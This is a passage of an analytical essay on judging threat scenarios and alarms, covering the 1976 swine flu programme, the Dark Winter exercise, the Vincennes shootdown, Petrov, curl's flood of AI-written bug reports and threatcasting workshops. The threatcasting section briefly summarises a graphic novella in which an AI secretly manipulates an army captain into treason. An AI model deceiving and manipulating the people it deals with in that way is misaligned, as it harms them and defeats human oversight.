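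Ten days into the campaign, three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic. The local coroner raised the possibility of a bad batch, and nine states suspended vaccination. A bad batch was a coherent explanation, but all three people had heart conditions, and laboratory tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Donald Millar, who ran the programme at the CDC, pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If clinics vaccinated a million people of that age, 100 to 120 of them would die within a day by coincidence.

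In November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, after receiving the vaccine. A CDC physician showed no interest in a single case. But after more reports from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey, the CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found signs that the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. Both this alarm and the false one in Pittsburgh began with a few people who had fallen ill or died after an injection, and comparing the cases with the usual rate showed that only this one was real.

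Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine since October, and doctors had found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. By January, the CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome about eleven times as likely. The risk of developing the syndrome was about one in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about one in two million.

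The estimate has changed little. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* quotes the CDC's more recent figure of about one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, and reports that about 450 people developed the syndrome after their injection. For 40 million people, these rates imply about 400 additional cases and 20 deaths.

### Was the swine flu programme justified?

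The officials were responding to a real virus that had spread between people. But Mathews's note was mistaken about the threat, because it described a catastrophe as certain when most of the experts thought even a mild pandemic unlikely. The threat the committee described may just have been an unlikely event that didn't happen.

Whether the programme was worth its cost depends on the action threshold. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. The federal budget for the programme was $135 million. If the programme could have prevented half the loss, the threshold would have been

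$135 million / (0.5 × $6 billion) = 4.5%.

If most people had stayed away and the programme had prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would have been 22.5%. An expert who privately put the chance of a pandemic at 20% should have supported the programme in the first case and opposed it in the second. An expert who put it at 2% should have opposed the programme in both.

Schoenbaum and colleagues made a fuller calculation, using estimates that some of the scientists involved in the decision gave anonymously. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic, they found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best use of the money. Vaccinating only adults aged 25 and over would be worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted. They published their results on 30 September, the day before vaccination began.

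Cooper had told Congress that he hoped to reach 95% of Americans, but a Gallup poll in August found that only 53% intended to have the vaccine. The 40 million people who got it were about 27% of adults. At these rates, the full programme was hard to justify economically by the time it started, though much of the money had already been spent.

In his memorandum, Sencer argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than "unnecessary death and illness". Ford later said that he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution". This defence is stronger when counting lives instead of money. At one death per two million people vaccinated, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107. If the vaccine could have prevented 100,000 deaths in a severe pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved lives on average as long as the probability of such a pandemic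 was above about 0.1%.

In March, nobody knew the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, so officials could not have made this calculation. The calculation also compares vaccination with doing nothing, whereas Alexander and Sabin wanted to have the vaccine ready and wait to use it. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that a government may reasonably start making vaccine at the first sign of a deadly strain, but they think it was a mistake to inject people on the evidence available in 1976.

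### Would officials have acted without the story of 1918?

The people involved in the decision had the 1918 pandemic in mind. When Dickson described the outbreak at Mathews's staff meeting, people began telling stories about 1918. Mathews bought copies of a new history of the pandemic for his colleagues and gave one to Ford. Cooper had grown up hearing about it from his father, a doctor.

Even so, the story may not have worked mainly by making a pandemic seem more probable. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" probability had to be greater than zero, and that this was reason enough to act if there was time. He argued that a politician could not tell voters after an epidemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. If he meant this, an accurate estimate of the probability would not have changed his mind. His reasoning resembles the one percent doctrine,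 and the memory of 1918 made the possible loss seem enormous.

Fear of blame also pushed officials towards mass vaccination. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. An aide to Ford called Sencer's memorandum "a gun to our head", because somebody would leak it if the president refused. Other supporters had their own aims. Kilbourne and Cooper, for example, wanted the public to take preventive medicine more seriously.

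Party politics is a less convincing explanation, although 1976 was an election year and some journalists suspected a political motive. Ford's advisers told him he had little to gain, because many voters would have sore arms in October if no pandemic came, and people would say he hadn't done enough if one did.

Officials in other countries heard about the same virus and chose smaller measures. Britain planned to vaccinate high-risk groups and keep a small stockpile, while Canada's health ministry recommended vaccinating about half the population. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva urged countries to store vaccine. The comparison is rough, because many countries lacked the money or factories to copy the American programme, and the outbreak had not happened there. Even so, a government could know about the 1918 pandemic and still decide not to vaccinate everyone.

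Neustadt and Fineberg believe that American officials were certain to do something in March 1976. Theories about pandemic cycles had given the experts a coherent story about why swine flu should return. Without that story, officials would probably still have bought some vaccine for a new strain that spread between people, but they would have found it harder to justify vaccinating the whole country in advance. The scale of the horror in 1918 seems to have mattered more to Mathews, and that was a vivid memory rather than a well-connected story.

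### The Dark Winter exercise

Smallpox disappeared as a natural disease in 1977. Any new outbreak would have to start with a laboratory accident or an attack, so planners had almost no base rate and relied heavily on scenarios. The best known came from Dark Winter, an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, former senior officials played members of the National Security Council, the president's main security advisers, during an imaginary attack. The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), included briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips for the players.

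In the story, someone releases smallpox in three American shopping malls. By the thirteenth day, 16,000 people have fallen ill, 1,000 have died, and the country is running out of vaccine, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) adds that the disease has reached 25 states and 15 other countries.

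The size of the disaster depended largely on the organisers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others. For Atlantic Storm, a later smallpox exercise, Center for Health Security (2022) gives a rate of three new infections per patient in the first round of spread and 0.25 in the next, to allow for vaccination and other controls. The table applies both assumptions to an invented attack that infects 3,000 people, and extends the 0.25 rate to a third round.

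| | Each patient infects ten others | Each infects three, then 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in the attack | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| First round of spread | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Second round | 300,000 | 2,250 |
| Third round | 3,000,000 | 563 |
| Total | 3,333,000 | About 14,800 |

The first total is about 225 times the second, although the attackers, motive and method are the same. Part of the gap arises because the first column leaves out control measures. A planner could find the plot equally coherent with either set of numbers, so its coherence doesn't help in choosing between them.

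The anthropologist Barrett traces Dark Winter's key assumptions to a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia and compares the two. That outbreak infected 175 people before the authorities stopped it. It was one of the worst in Europe after the Second World War, so it was a poor guide to how smallpox usually spreads. A polemical Fox News article also challenged the exercise's results, using research by CDC scientists who had found smallpox much less infectious than commonly thought.

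Estimates of the smallpox threat could be too low as well as too high. Scientific American points out that models of smallpox had to use data from Africa before 1977. The virus might behave very differently in a modern city where few people have been vaccinated, and it could spread faster there.

### The plan for health workers

In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a voluntary smallpox vaccination programme for people who would have to respond to an attack. It was to start with about half a million health workers and expand in phases to 10.5 million people. Bush also ordered vaccination for about half a million military personnel but did not recommend the vaccine to the general public.

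In a model published at about the same time, Samuel Bozzette and colleagues estimated that vaccinating health workers across the country would kill about 25 people. It would still save lives on average if the probability of a smallpox attack was above 22% for an attack on a single building, or above 0.2% for a large attack through airports. Vaccinating the public as well would kill about 480 people and would be worthwhile only if an attack was much more likely.

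The threshold for the airport attack is 1/110 of the threshold for the building attack, because far more people would die. A story can therefore make a precaution look worthwhile by making an attack seem deadlier, even if it doesn't make the attack seem more probable. If a scenario exaggerates how fast smallpox spreads, it exaggerates the loss, L, and planners who rely on it will set their threshold for action too low, even if their estimate of the probability, p, is right.

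Few health workers volunteered. By the end of October 2003, about 38,000 civilians had taken the vaccine, 8% of the first target. Many hospitals and workers doubted that an attack was likely, and they worried about side effects and who would pay for them. The later phases never got under way.

Doctors also began to report heart problems, which officials had not expected from the historical records. In a review, Christine Casey and colleagues counted 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining among the vaccinated civilians, about one in 1,800. Another ten people had heart attacks or similar events, though it was unclear whether the vaccine had caused them. Officials told people with heart disease not to take the vaccine. As in 1976, a side effect that planners had left out of their decision helped to end the programme.

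### How much did Dark Winter matter?

According to Scientific American, the vaccination plan drew partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, of which Dark Winter was the gravest. It is hard to tell whether the government would have chosen a different plan without such scenarios.

In the eighteen months between the exercise and Bush's announcement, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, and someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which its intelligence agencies wrongly believed had biological weapons. Any of these could have led officials to prepare for smallpox.

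The anthrax letters were evidence that someone could obtain a biological weapon and was willing to use it on Americans. But anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and nothing about the letters suggested that anyone outside the known laboratories had smallpox. A planner who treated them as proof of a coming smallpox epidemic would have needed a story to connect the two. Dark Winter offered one, and it may have had more influence on which disease officials feared than on whether they prepared for an attack at all.

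Bush defended the plan by citing the attacks of September 2001 and his government's belief that hostile regimes might have the virus. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent but that it was prudent to prepare. These reasons don't depend on the figures in Dark Winter. The coming war alone would have given him a reason to vaccinate soldiers and the hospital staff who might have to treat the first patients, so he could well have chosen a similar plan without the exercise.

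The Iraqi smallpox attack that officials feared was a mistaken threat. The absence of an attack by anyone else doesn't show how probable one was. On the evidence of late 2002, the case for vaccinating health workers depended mainly on whether a very large attack had more than about a one in 500 chance of happening, which nobody could reliably determine. Vaccinating half a million of them was therefore a defensible precaution, but the evidence for expanding the programme to 10 million people was weaker.

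Officials had also kept buying the vaccine separate from using it, as Alexander had wanted in 1976. After the 2001 attacks, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American and put most of it in storage. When few people volunteered and the heart problems appeared, the government could skip the later phases and still have vaccine ready for an outbreak.

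## Judging an alarm by how well it fits a story

Officials who worried about smallpox had months to watch for an attack while most of their vaccine stayed in storage, but a naval officer who sees an unknown aircraft coming towards his ship may have five minutes. He can't investigate much in that time, so he is likely to ask whether the alarm fits a story. If the plane has left an enemy airfield during a battle and is flying straight at him, an attack would explain everything he can see.

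Checking whether an alarm's details fit the story of an attack can be a good test if such details turn up more often in real attacks than in false alarms. But someone in a hurry can easily forget to ask how well the same details would fit something harmless.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), compared the data the ship's systems recorded with what the crew remembered seeing and reporting.

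The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. They were in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The plane left 27 minutes late and did not answer warnings. After Iraq attacked another American ship, USS Stark, in 1987, the navy had told its captains that they didn't have to wait to be shot at.

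Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles seven minutes after the ship detected the plane. The crew's reports differed from the recordings in several ways.

| | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s had used |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | A descent in the last half-minute before firing |
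| Course | Inside the civilian airway, three or four miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The military code appeared only once, early in the flight. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and had to adjust the range by hand to follow the plane as it flew away. If he didn't adjust it, the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

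Most of the other evidence fitted an airliner as well as it fitted a fighter. The plane flew straight towards the Vincennes, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airway, so an airliner following its route would have done the same. The navy's standard radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so an airline pilot might have ignored one he heard. The plane also gave off no radar signals suggesting it was a fighter, which was partly why Rogers held his fire at 20 miles.

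A fighter is much more likely than an airliner to send a military code or to descend towards a warship a few minutes after take-off. The reports that the aircraft had done these two things were therefore the best evidence of an attack, but both reports were wrong.

Experience may have misled the crew too. In the month before, American ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, 125 of them Iranian military planes and only 2 commercial. But crews mostly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. A better base rate would have been the share of planes leaving Bandar Abbas that were airliners. Ten airline flights were due to leave that day, and the ships had received a schedule that included Flight 655.

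### Scenario fulfilment and its doubters

The false report of a descent is the hardest to explain, because the display in front of the man who made it would have shown the plane climbing. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, called fatigue and the stress of combat the most reasonable explanation. He cited navy medical specialists' suggestion that this could be a case of "scenario fulfillment".

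In scenario fulfilment, someone convinced of what is happening rejects conflicting information and misperceives other information so that it fits. The man had no doubt that an F-14 was attacking. An attacking fighter would probably descend, so he perceived the aircraft's climb as a descent. He kept repeating this over the ship's internal radio circuit and was reportedly shouting by the end. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own display, which would also have shown a climb.

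The explanation is plausible but weakly supported. The specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist, arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and they offered the idea cautiously. A tired man could also misread a falling number, such as the plane's distance, as its altitude without having any scenario in mind. Three other crew members agreed that the plane was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it wasn't clear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were relying on what the first man said, their agreement added no evidence.

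Scenario fulfilment also explains the F-14 label less well than it explains the descent. The label began with a real signal, probably from the wrong aircraft. The crew's expectations may have made them quick to accept it, but a crew with no expectations could have made the same mistake with the equipment. One officer suggested that the plane might be commercial, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

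Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because a plane at 13,500 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept treating the plane as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had the same duty to defend his ship. If Crowe was right, the action threshold was so low that even an accurate report of the plane's altitude might not have saved it. But Crowe was defending his own forces, and he had already given the public a mistaken account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first said the plane had been outside its air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

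The crew of another American ship, USS Sides, were tracking the same plane from about 18 miles away. Seconds before the Vincennes fired, they decided that the plane was not hostile, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. This suggests that the instrument readings alone would not have led every crew to see an attack. The comparison is imperfect because the crew of the Sides were not in a gun battle and had less to lose by waiting.

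### Petrov and the five missiles

Five years earlier, a Soviet officer had also asked whether an alarm made sense, and decided that it did not. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile bases. The computers reported one missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

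Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to be enormous, because it would have to destroy the Soviet missiles before anyone could launch them. A strike with five would have left nearly all of those missiles intact and invited retaliation.

The argument works because it compares what a real attack would look like with what a fault would look like. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but 80% of satellite faults would show so few. An officer who had thought an attack as likely as a fault would then lower its probability from 50% to about 6%. This result depends on a theory of how Americans would fight. If the officer thought that half of all first strikes would begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the probability would fall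 only to 38%.

Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave many years later, when he knew he had been right. Besides the number of missiles, his reasons were that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, that the warning had passed the computer's checks suspiciously fast, and that ground radar had not confirmed any missiles. The radar was an independent check, but it could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon. The lack of confirmation therefore meant little at first, though it could later become better evidence than any theory about American plans.

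We can't tell which of these reasons was decisive. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning if he had passed it on as real, so the common claim that he prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence.

His test could also have failed with a real attack, much as American agencies dismissed the warnings they had before September 2001. An attacker who knows what the defender expects can choose to look harmless. Crowe argued that an attacking pilot might prefer to fly in the airway over the Gulf if doing so confused his target. People who want others to believe in a threat that doesn't exist can give a false report the features of a true one.

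### Reports of flaws that did not exist

This happened to curl, a free program and software library that transfers data over the internet. The project ran a "bug bounty", which paid people who reported security flaws. Over six years, it paid $86,000 for 78 confirmed flaws, according to Open Source Security's *curl vs ai with daniel stenberg* (2025).

Bad reports of software flaws used to be easy to recognise, because most were a few lines long and explained very little. A long, careful report with technical evidence was a sign that somebody had studied the code. Then AI chatbots made it possible to produce such a report in minutes. One described a flaw in curl in detail, but it included debugging information for functions that don't exist in curl and invented memory addresses.

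Security reports get priority over everything else at curl, and long ones take time to check. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, says in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that each report takes the team a couple of hours, though most members have other jobs. By December 2025 he was spending whole weeks on them. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve submissions through the main reporting site in seven days, none of which the team had confirmed.

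The share of reports that described a real security flaw fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. If every false report takes two hours, the time the team spent on false reports for each real flaw would have risen from 10 hours to between 38 and 58.

### What polish is worth as evidence

A report is polished if it is well written, detailed and technically fluent. Suppose a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 are true, so the prior probability that a report is true is 10%. Suppose also that 60% of the true reports are polished but only 10% of the false ones are, because writing a polished report takes knowledge and effort.

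The project then receives 60 true polished reports and 90 false ones, so a polished report has a 40% chance of being true. Now suppose that everyone starts using AI, so that 95% of true reports and 90% of false ones are polished. The project then receives 95 true polished reports and 810 false ones. A polished report is now true about 10% of the time, almost exactly the prior probability.

| Share of true reports that are polished | Share of false reports that are polished | Polished reports per 1,000 | Chance that a polished report is true |
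|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 150 | 40% |
| 95% | 90% | 905 | About 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 870 | 7% |

The ratio of the first two columns determines how strongly polish counts as evidence. When polish is six times as common in true reports as in false ones, it multiplies the odds that a report is true by six. When it is 95/90 times as common, it multiplies them by about 1.06. Polish therefore loses its value as evidence when it becomes common in false reports, even if it stays common in true ones.

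A reader who learned to trust polish under the old conditions will believe that a polished report has a 40% chance of being true when it now has a 10% chance. The reader can make this mistake without having changed how they judge reports. The team also loses a quick way to sort its work. It could previously put the 850 unpolished reports at the bottom of the pile, though 40 of them were true, but now only 95 reports are unpolished.

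In the last row of the table, false reports are more likely than real ones to be polished, so polish has become a warning sign. Something like this seems to have happened at curl. Slides for a talk by Stenberg list excessive politeness and perfect English without typos among the signs of "AI slop", his name for worthless AI-written submissions.

But rejecting every report that involved AI would have missed real flaws. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, reported that curl was preparing to announce three confirmed flaws, all found by AI tools. Two months earlier, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, described working through 809 possible problems from two AI tools, about 15% of which led to fixes. He was working with the people behind those tools, whereas the slop came from people who, in his view, had neither understood nor verified what the AI had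 told them. The team could not tell from a report's prose whether its sender had done either.

### How curl changed its rules

Stenberg first tried to make people take responsibility for their reports. According to LWN, he added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans didn't work well because anyone could open a new account, but public shaming helped a little.

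The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne, a website for such reports, to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the payments. In mid-March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* thought slop might have become less frequent but it was too early to tell.

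Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April slop was no longer a problem. About 15 or 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. That share was at least as high as before the flood. Nearly every report now involved AI.

Better AI tools are probably a large part of the explanation. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects said they had seen the same trend. Ending curl's bounty removed people's financial reason to submit junk to curl, but it can't have caused the change in those other projects.

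### Report quality in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Stenberg said made-up reports were practically gone and complained that many people still believed curl was suffering from them. The project's new problem was a flood of mostly accurate reports. By May it was already receiving more than one a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026).

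An accurate report can still exaggerate a threat. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports that claimed a vulnerability in curl turned out to describe an ordinary bug. Another 15 or 16% described real vulnerabilities, and roughly two in five described neither. Some of this last group reported behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, which Stenberg calls a common mistake.

In November, the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities from its automatic scanner. The curl team's verdicts show how the errors had changed.

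| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it described. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. The comparison with earlier months is slightly unfair, because the team had also begun to require more before accepting a low-severity vulnerability.

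Many of the new reports rely on strange sequences of commands or combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Such a report can be true in every detail even though the harm it describes is very improbable. A scanner can check that a chain of events is possible, but it has more trouble predicting whether the chain will ever occur outside a test.

An improbable chain of events can still deserve attention. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used the same scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on a victim's computer, but only if the victim uploaded a file of about the right size and several other conditions held. The curl team thought a successful attack was unlikely and a crash more probable, but it still shortened its release schedule by two weeks to deliver the repair sooner. A hijacked computer would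 be a serious harm and the repair took fairly little effort, so even a low probability justified acting.

Curl's developers now ask for evidence that is harder to fake than good prose. A guide by Stenberg tells reporters to include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. A chatbot can invent debugger output, but the team can check a reproducer by running it. This only shows that the behaviour is real, though. Anthropic's 45 reports came with reproducers, and most of the problems they demonstrated were still minor.

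The guide also asks for a short opening paragraph in the reporter's own words, on the grounds that someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences hasn't understood it. Such a paragraph would be weaker evidence than a reproducer, because a reporter could ask an AI to write it in a plain, human style.

From 26 October 2026, curl began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders could help assess them. Stenberg said the maintainers were overloaded and the flood of reports was the only reason for the change. Handling reports in public gives attackers a little longer to exploit minor flaws before users receive the fix. So even mostly accurate reports can weaken security when there are too many to check.

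### Experts judge AI-written threat scenarios

A planner usually has to judge a threat scenario by reading it, whereas the people who judged curl's reports could often test a claim by running the code. In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) tested how experts judge scenarios from an AI system of the same name, which they had built at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The AI takes a diagram of a computer system and lists ways someone could attack it.

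Crossman and colleagues gave it diagrams of eight real banking systems, and it wrote 28 to 35 scenarios for each, 246 in total. For each system, they asked one expert who had already analysed its threats by hand how far they agreed that each scenario was a realistic threat. The expert also judged separately whether each scenario was a false positive, meaning it was not an actual threat or not possible.

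| Was the scenario realistic? | Not a false positive | False positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 126 | 16 | 142 |
| Neutral | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Disagreed or strongly disagreed | 7 | 66 | 73 |
| Total | 161 | 85 | 246 |

The experts generally found the scenarios clear, yet they judged 85 of them, or 35%, to be false positives. Because nearly all the scenarios were clear, clarity was little help in telling the good ones from the bad.

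The experts' judgements of realism were much more useful. They called 78% of the genuine threats realistic but only 19% of the false positives, a ratio of about four to one. If only 10% of the scenarios in a collection were genuine, a realistic rating would raise the probability that a scenario was genuine from 10% to about 32%. Most of the scenarios that an expert found realistic would therefore still be false.

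Unlike many planners, the experts knew the systems in detail. A scenario in which an attacker steals data from an unprotected server may look realistic to someone who doesn't know that the bank has no such server. Similarly, a member of the water company's board might find a story about poison realistic without knowing how long the water spends in treatment.

The 16 scenarios that an expert called both realistic and false are harder to interpret. An expert may have meant that such attacks happen elsewhere but could not happen to this system, or may have answered inconsistently. Keeping only the scenarios rated realistic would have excluded 35 of the 161 genuine threats, mostly ones the expert had rated neutral.

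The figures probably make realism look like a better guide than it is. The same person answered both questions about each scenario, so an expert who had just called a threat unrealistic would be inclined to call it a false positive too. Nobody attacked the systems to see which scenarios would work, and no second expert checked the answers. Crossman and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo, and newer, far more capable models might produce fewer false positives.

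Neither question was about how probable the attack was. An expert could reasonably call a scenario realistic and not a false positive even if it would happen to one bank in a million years. The answers could help a bank remove impossible threats from its list, but the bank would still need to estimate how probable the 161 others were before deciding which were worth paying to prevent.

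## Using threat scenarios without overrating them

The bank's experts could cross out impossible attacks only because a program had first given them a list. Planners need a way to think of threats that nobody has seen yet, and writing stories is one of the easiest. They then have to avoid treating the stories as forecasts.

### The case for writing scenarios

The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 blamed them partly on a "failure of imagination". Montgomery and Nelson say this failure has haunted American policymakers, and it helps explain why policymakers now commission fiction about future threats.

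But people had imagined something like the September 11 attacks. In Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor*, an aircraft crashes into the Capitol, and on the day of the attacks journalists interviewed him as a terrorism expert. American agencies also had their own warnings, but they dismissed the threat as very unlikely. More stories would have helped only if they had led the agencies to consider an attack more likely, or to act even though they thought it unlikely.

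The sociologist Lee Clarke argues for acting on low or unknown probabilities. In what he calls possibilistic thinking, planners focus on how much harm an event would do instead of how likely it is. This suits events whose probability is impossible to estimate or so low that planners round it down to zero. For example, if the water company's board rounds a 0.8% yearly probability of poisoning down to zero, it turns down a measure that would save an average of $1.2 million a year after costs.

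Possibilistic thinking can also reveal weaknesses that matter in many emergencies. Montgomery and Nelson list some that the smallpox exercise Dark Winter exposed: hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients, state and federal officials clashed over policy, and planners had thought of civilians only as victims when they could also help. These lessons would be useful in an influenza pandemic, even if the exercise greatly exaggerated how fast smallpox spreads.

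### Threatcasting

Some planners have turned this approach into a procedure. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018) describes workshops that Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point run to explore threats about ten years ahead. Participants listen to experts, then split into groups of three or four. Each group rolls a 20-sided die to choose some of the experts' points and combines them into a story about a person in a particular place who faces a problem. The group then looks at the same events from the adversary's side. Finally, it works backwards from the harm to the present, marking "gates" (actions that defenders could take) and "flags" (events outside their control that would show the imagined future approaching).

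At a workshop in 2017, one group invented Gill, a technology billionaire whose team is building an AI to manage a city's electricity supply. A childhood friend persuades him to move the team to a university in a small, rich Middle Eastern country. In 2027, the team discovers that the friend has been passing the AI to the government, which is using it to direct a robot army against a neighbour's infrastructure.

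This story depends on so many events that its probability must be tiny, but it could still lead to good precautions. One of the group's gates was to urge countries to protect their infrastructure and build spare capacity into critical systems, which would also help against storms and ordinary hackers. Another gate was to make AI research open, shared, and controlled by no single country. That might help in Gill's world, but it could do harm in a world where a hostile government copies published research. To choose between these precautions, a planner needs to know which world is more probable, but none of the method's four phases includes an estimate of probability.

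The flags need the same scrutiny. One of the group's flags was economic incentives to develop AI. Such incentives would exist in almost any future, with or without a robot army, so seeing them is hardly evidence for Gill's story. A better flag would be a small country starting to buy far more robots than its factories could use.

Vanatta and Johnson suggest checking later whether each flag appeared on time, which would test the stories. They also claim that threatcasting in 1935 could have come closer than most methods to predicting Hiroshima, but this is speculation.

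Presenting the results to decision-makers creates another risk. Because senior officers might not read a technical report, the team turned one of its themes into a four-page graphic novella in which an AI secretly manipulates an army captain into treason. The workshop had produced more than ten stories on that theme, but a general who reads only the novella gets a single vivid plot, without the variations or the reasoning behind it.

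### How scenarios distort judgement

Montgomery and Nelson think scenarios can be valuable but warn that they distort judgement through fear, the appeal of added detail, and anchoring on a first estimate. Anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario, but even planners who have several may fix on one.

Commissioning a scenario can make the problem worse. When an agency asks futurists to explore a threat, it receives a pile of material about that threat and may come to think it more likely, even though the material exists only because the agency asked for it.

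Familiarity can lead planners to rate a threat too high or too low. They tend to accept scenarios that match what they already believe and reject those that don't. A board that remembers a case of sabotage may therefore overrate the next sabotage story and ignore a warning about a new kind of chemical leak.

A scenario can also change an organisation. Most of RAND's 1960 nuclear war scenarios involved a surprise attack. Montgomery and Nelson argue that such scenarios encourage governments to build procedures for very fast decisions and to adapt their warning systems to one kind of attack. Those systems may then keep finding possible signs of that attack, which would make the scenario seem right. But we can't tell from the share of scenarios about surprise attack how probable RAND's analysts thought one was. They may have studied it so often because it would have done the most damage.

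After watching the film *WarGames*, President Reagan asked how secure the American nuclear command system was. His response suggests an easy way to use a striking story. A question like this takes little effort to ask, and the answer is useful whether or not the plot is realistic. President Clinton's spending on biodefence after reading a novel was a much bigger commitment.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend that scenarios change as little as possible about the world, stay within what organisations can do, and include some ordinary dangers. These rules would exclude many absurd plots, but also possibly some true warnings. In 2000, a reviewer might easily have rejected a story in which nineteen men hijack four airliners on the same morning.

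### Separating the writers from the estimators

Carpenter and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which is to have one group write the stories and another judge them. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those someone has imagined, and those nobody has thought of. People who assume nothing can be worse than the past will overlook the last two kinds, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

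In their model, an agency writes a story about an AI catastrophe. Experienced underwriters then estimate λ, the expected number of such events per year, and ξ, the average loss from each. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly loss, λξ. The agency combines this figure with the estimates for other risks, publishes the result and writes another story.

An analyst who never writes such stories will still think of some of the risks. If he notices a fraction π of them, he underestimates the expected loss by

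(1 − π)λξ.

For example, if an event has a yearly probability of 0.1% and would cost $50 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst who notices only a fifth of such risks misses an average of $40 million of that expected loss.

The same process can also produce a false alarm, or mistaken red line event. Suppose a regulator would ban or delay AI if the expected yearly loss from all AI risks exceeded $10 billion, and a frightening story leads the underwriters to overestimate both the probability and the loss by a factor of five.

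| | Correct estimate | Inflated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Expected yearly loss from this event | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss from other risks | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $13 billion |

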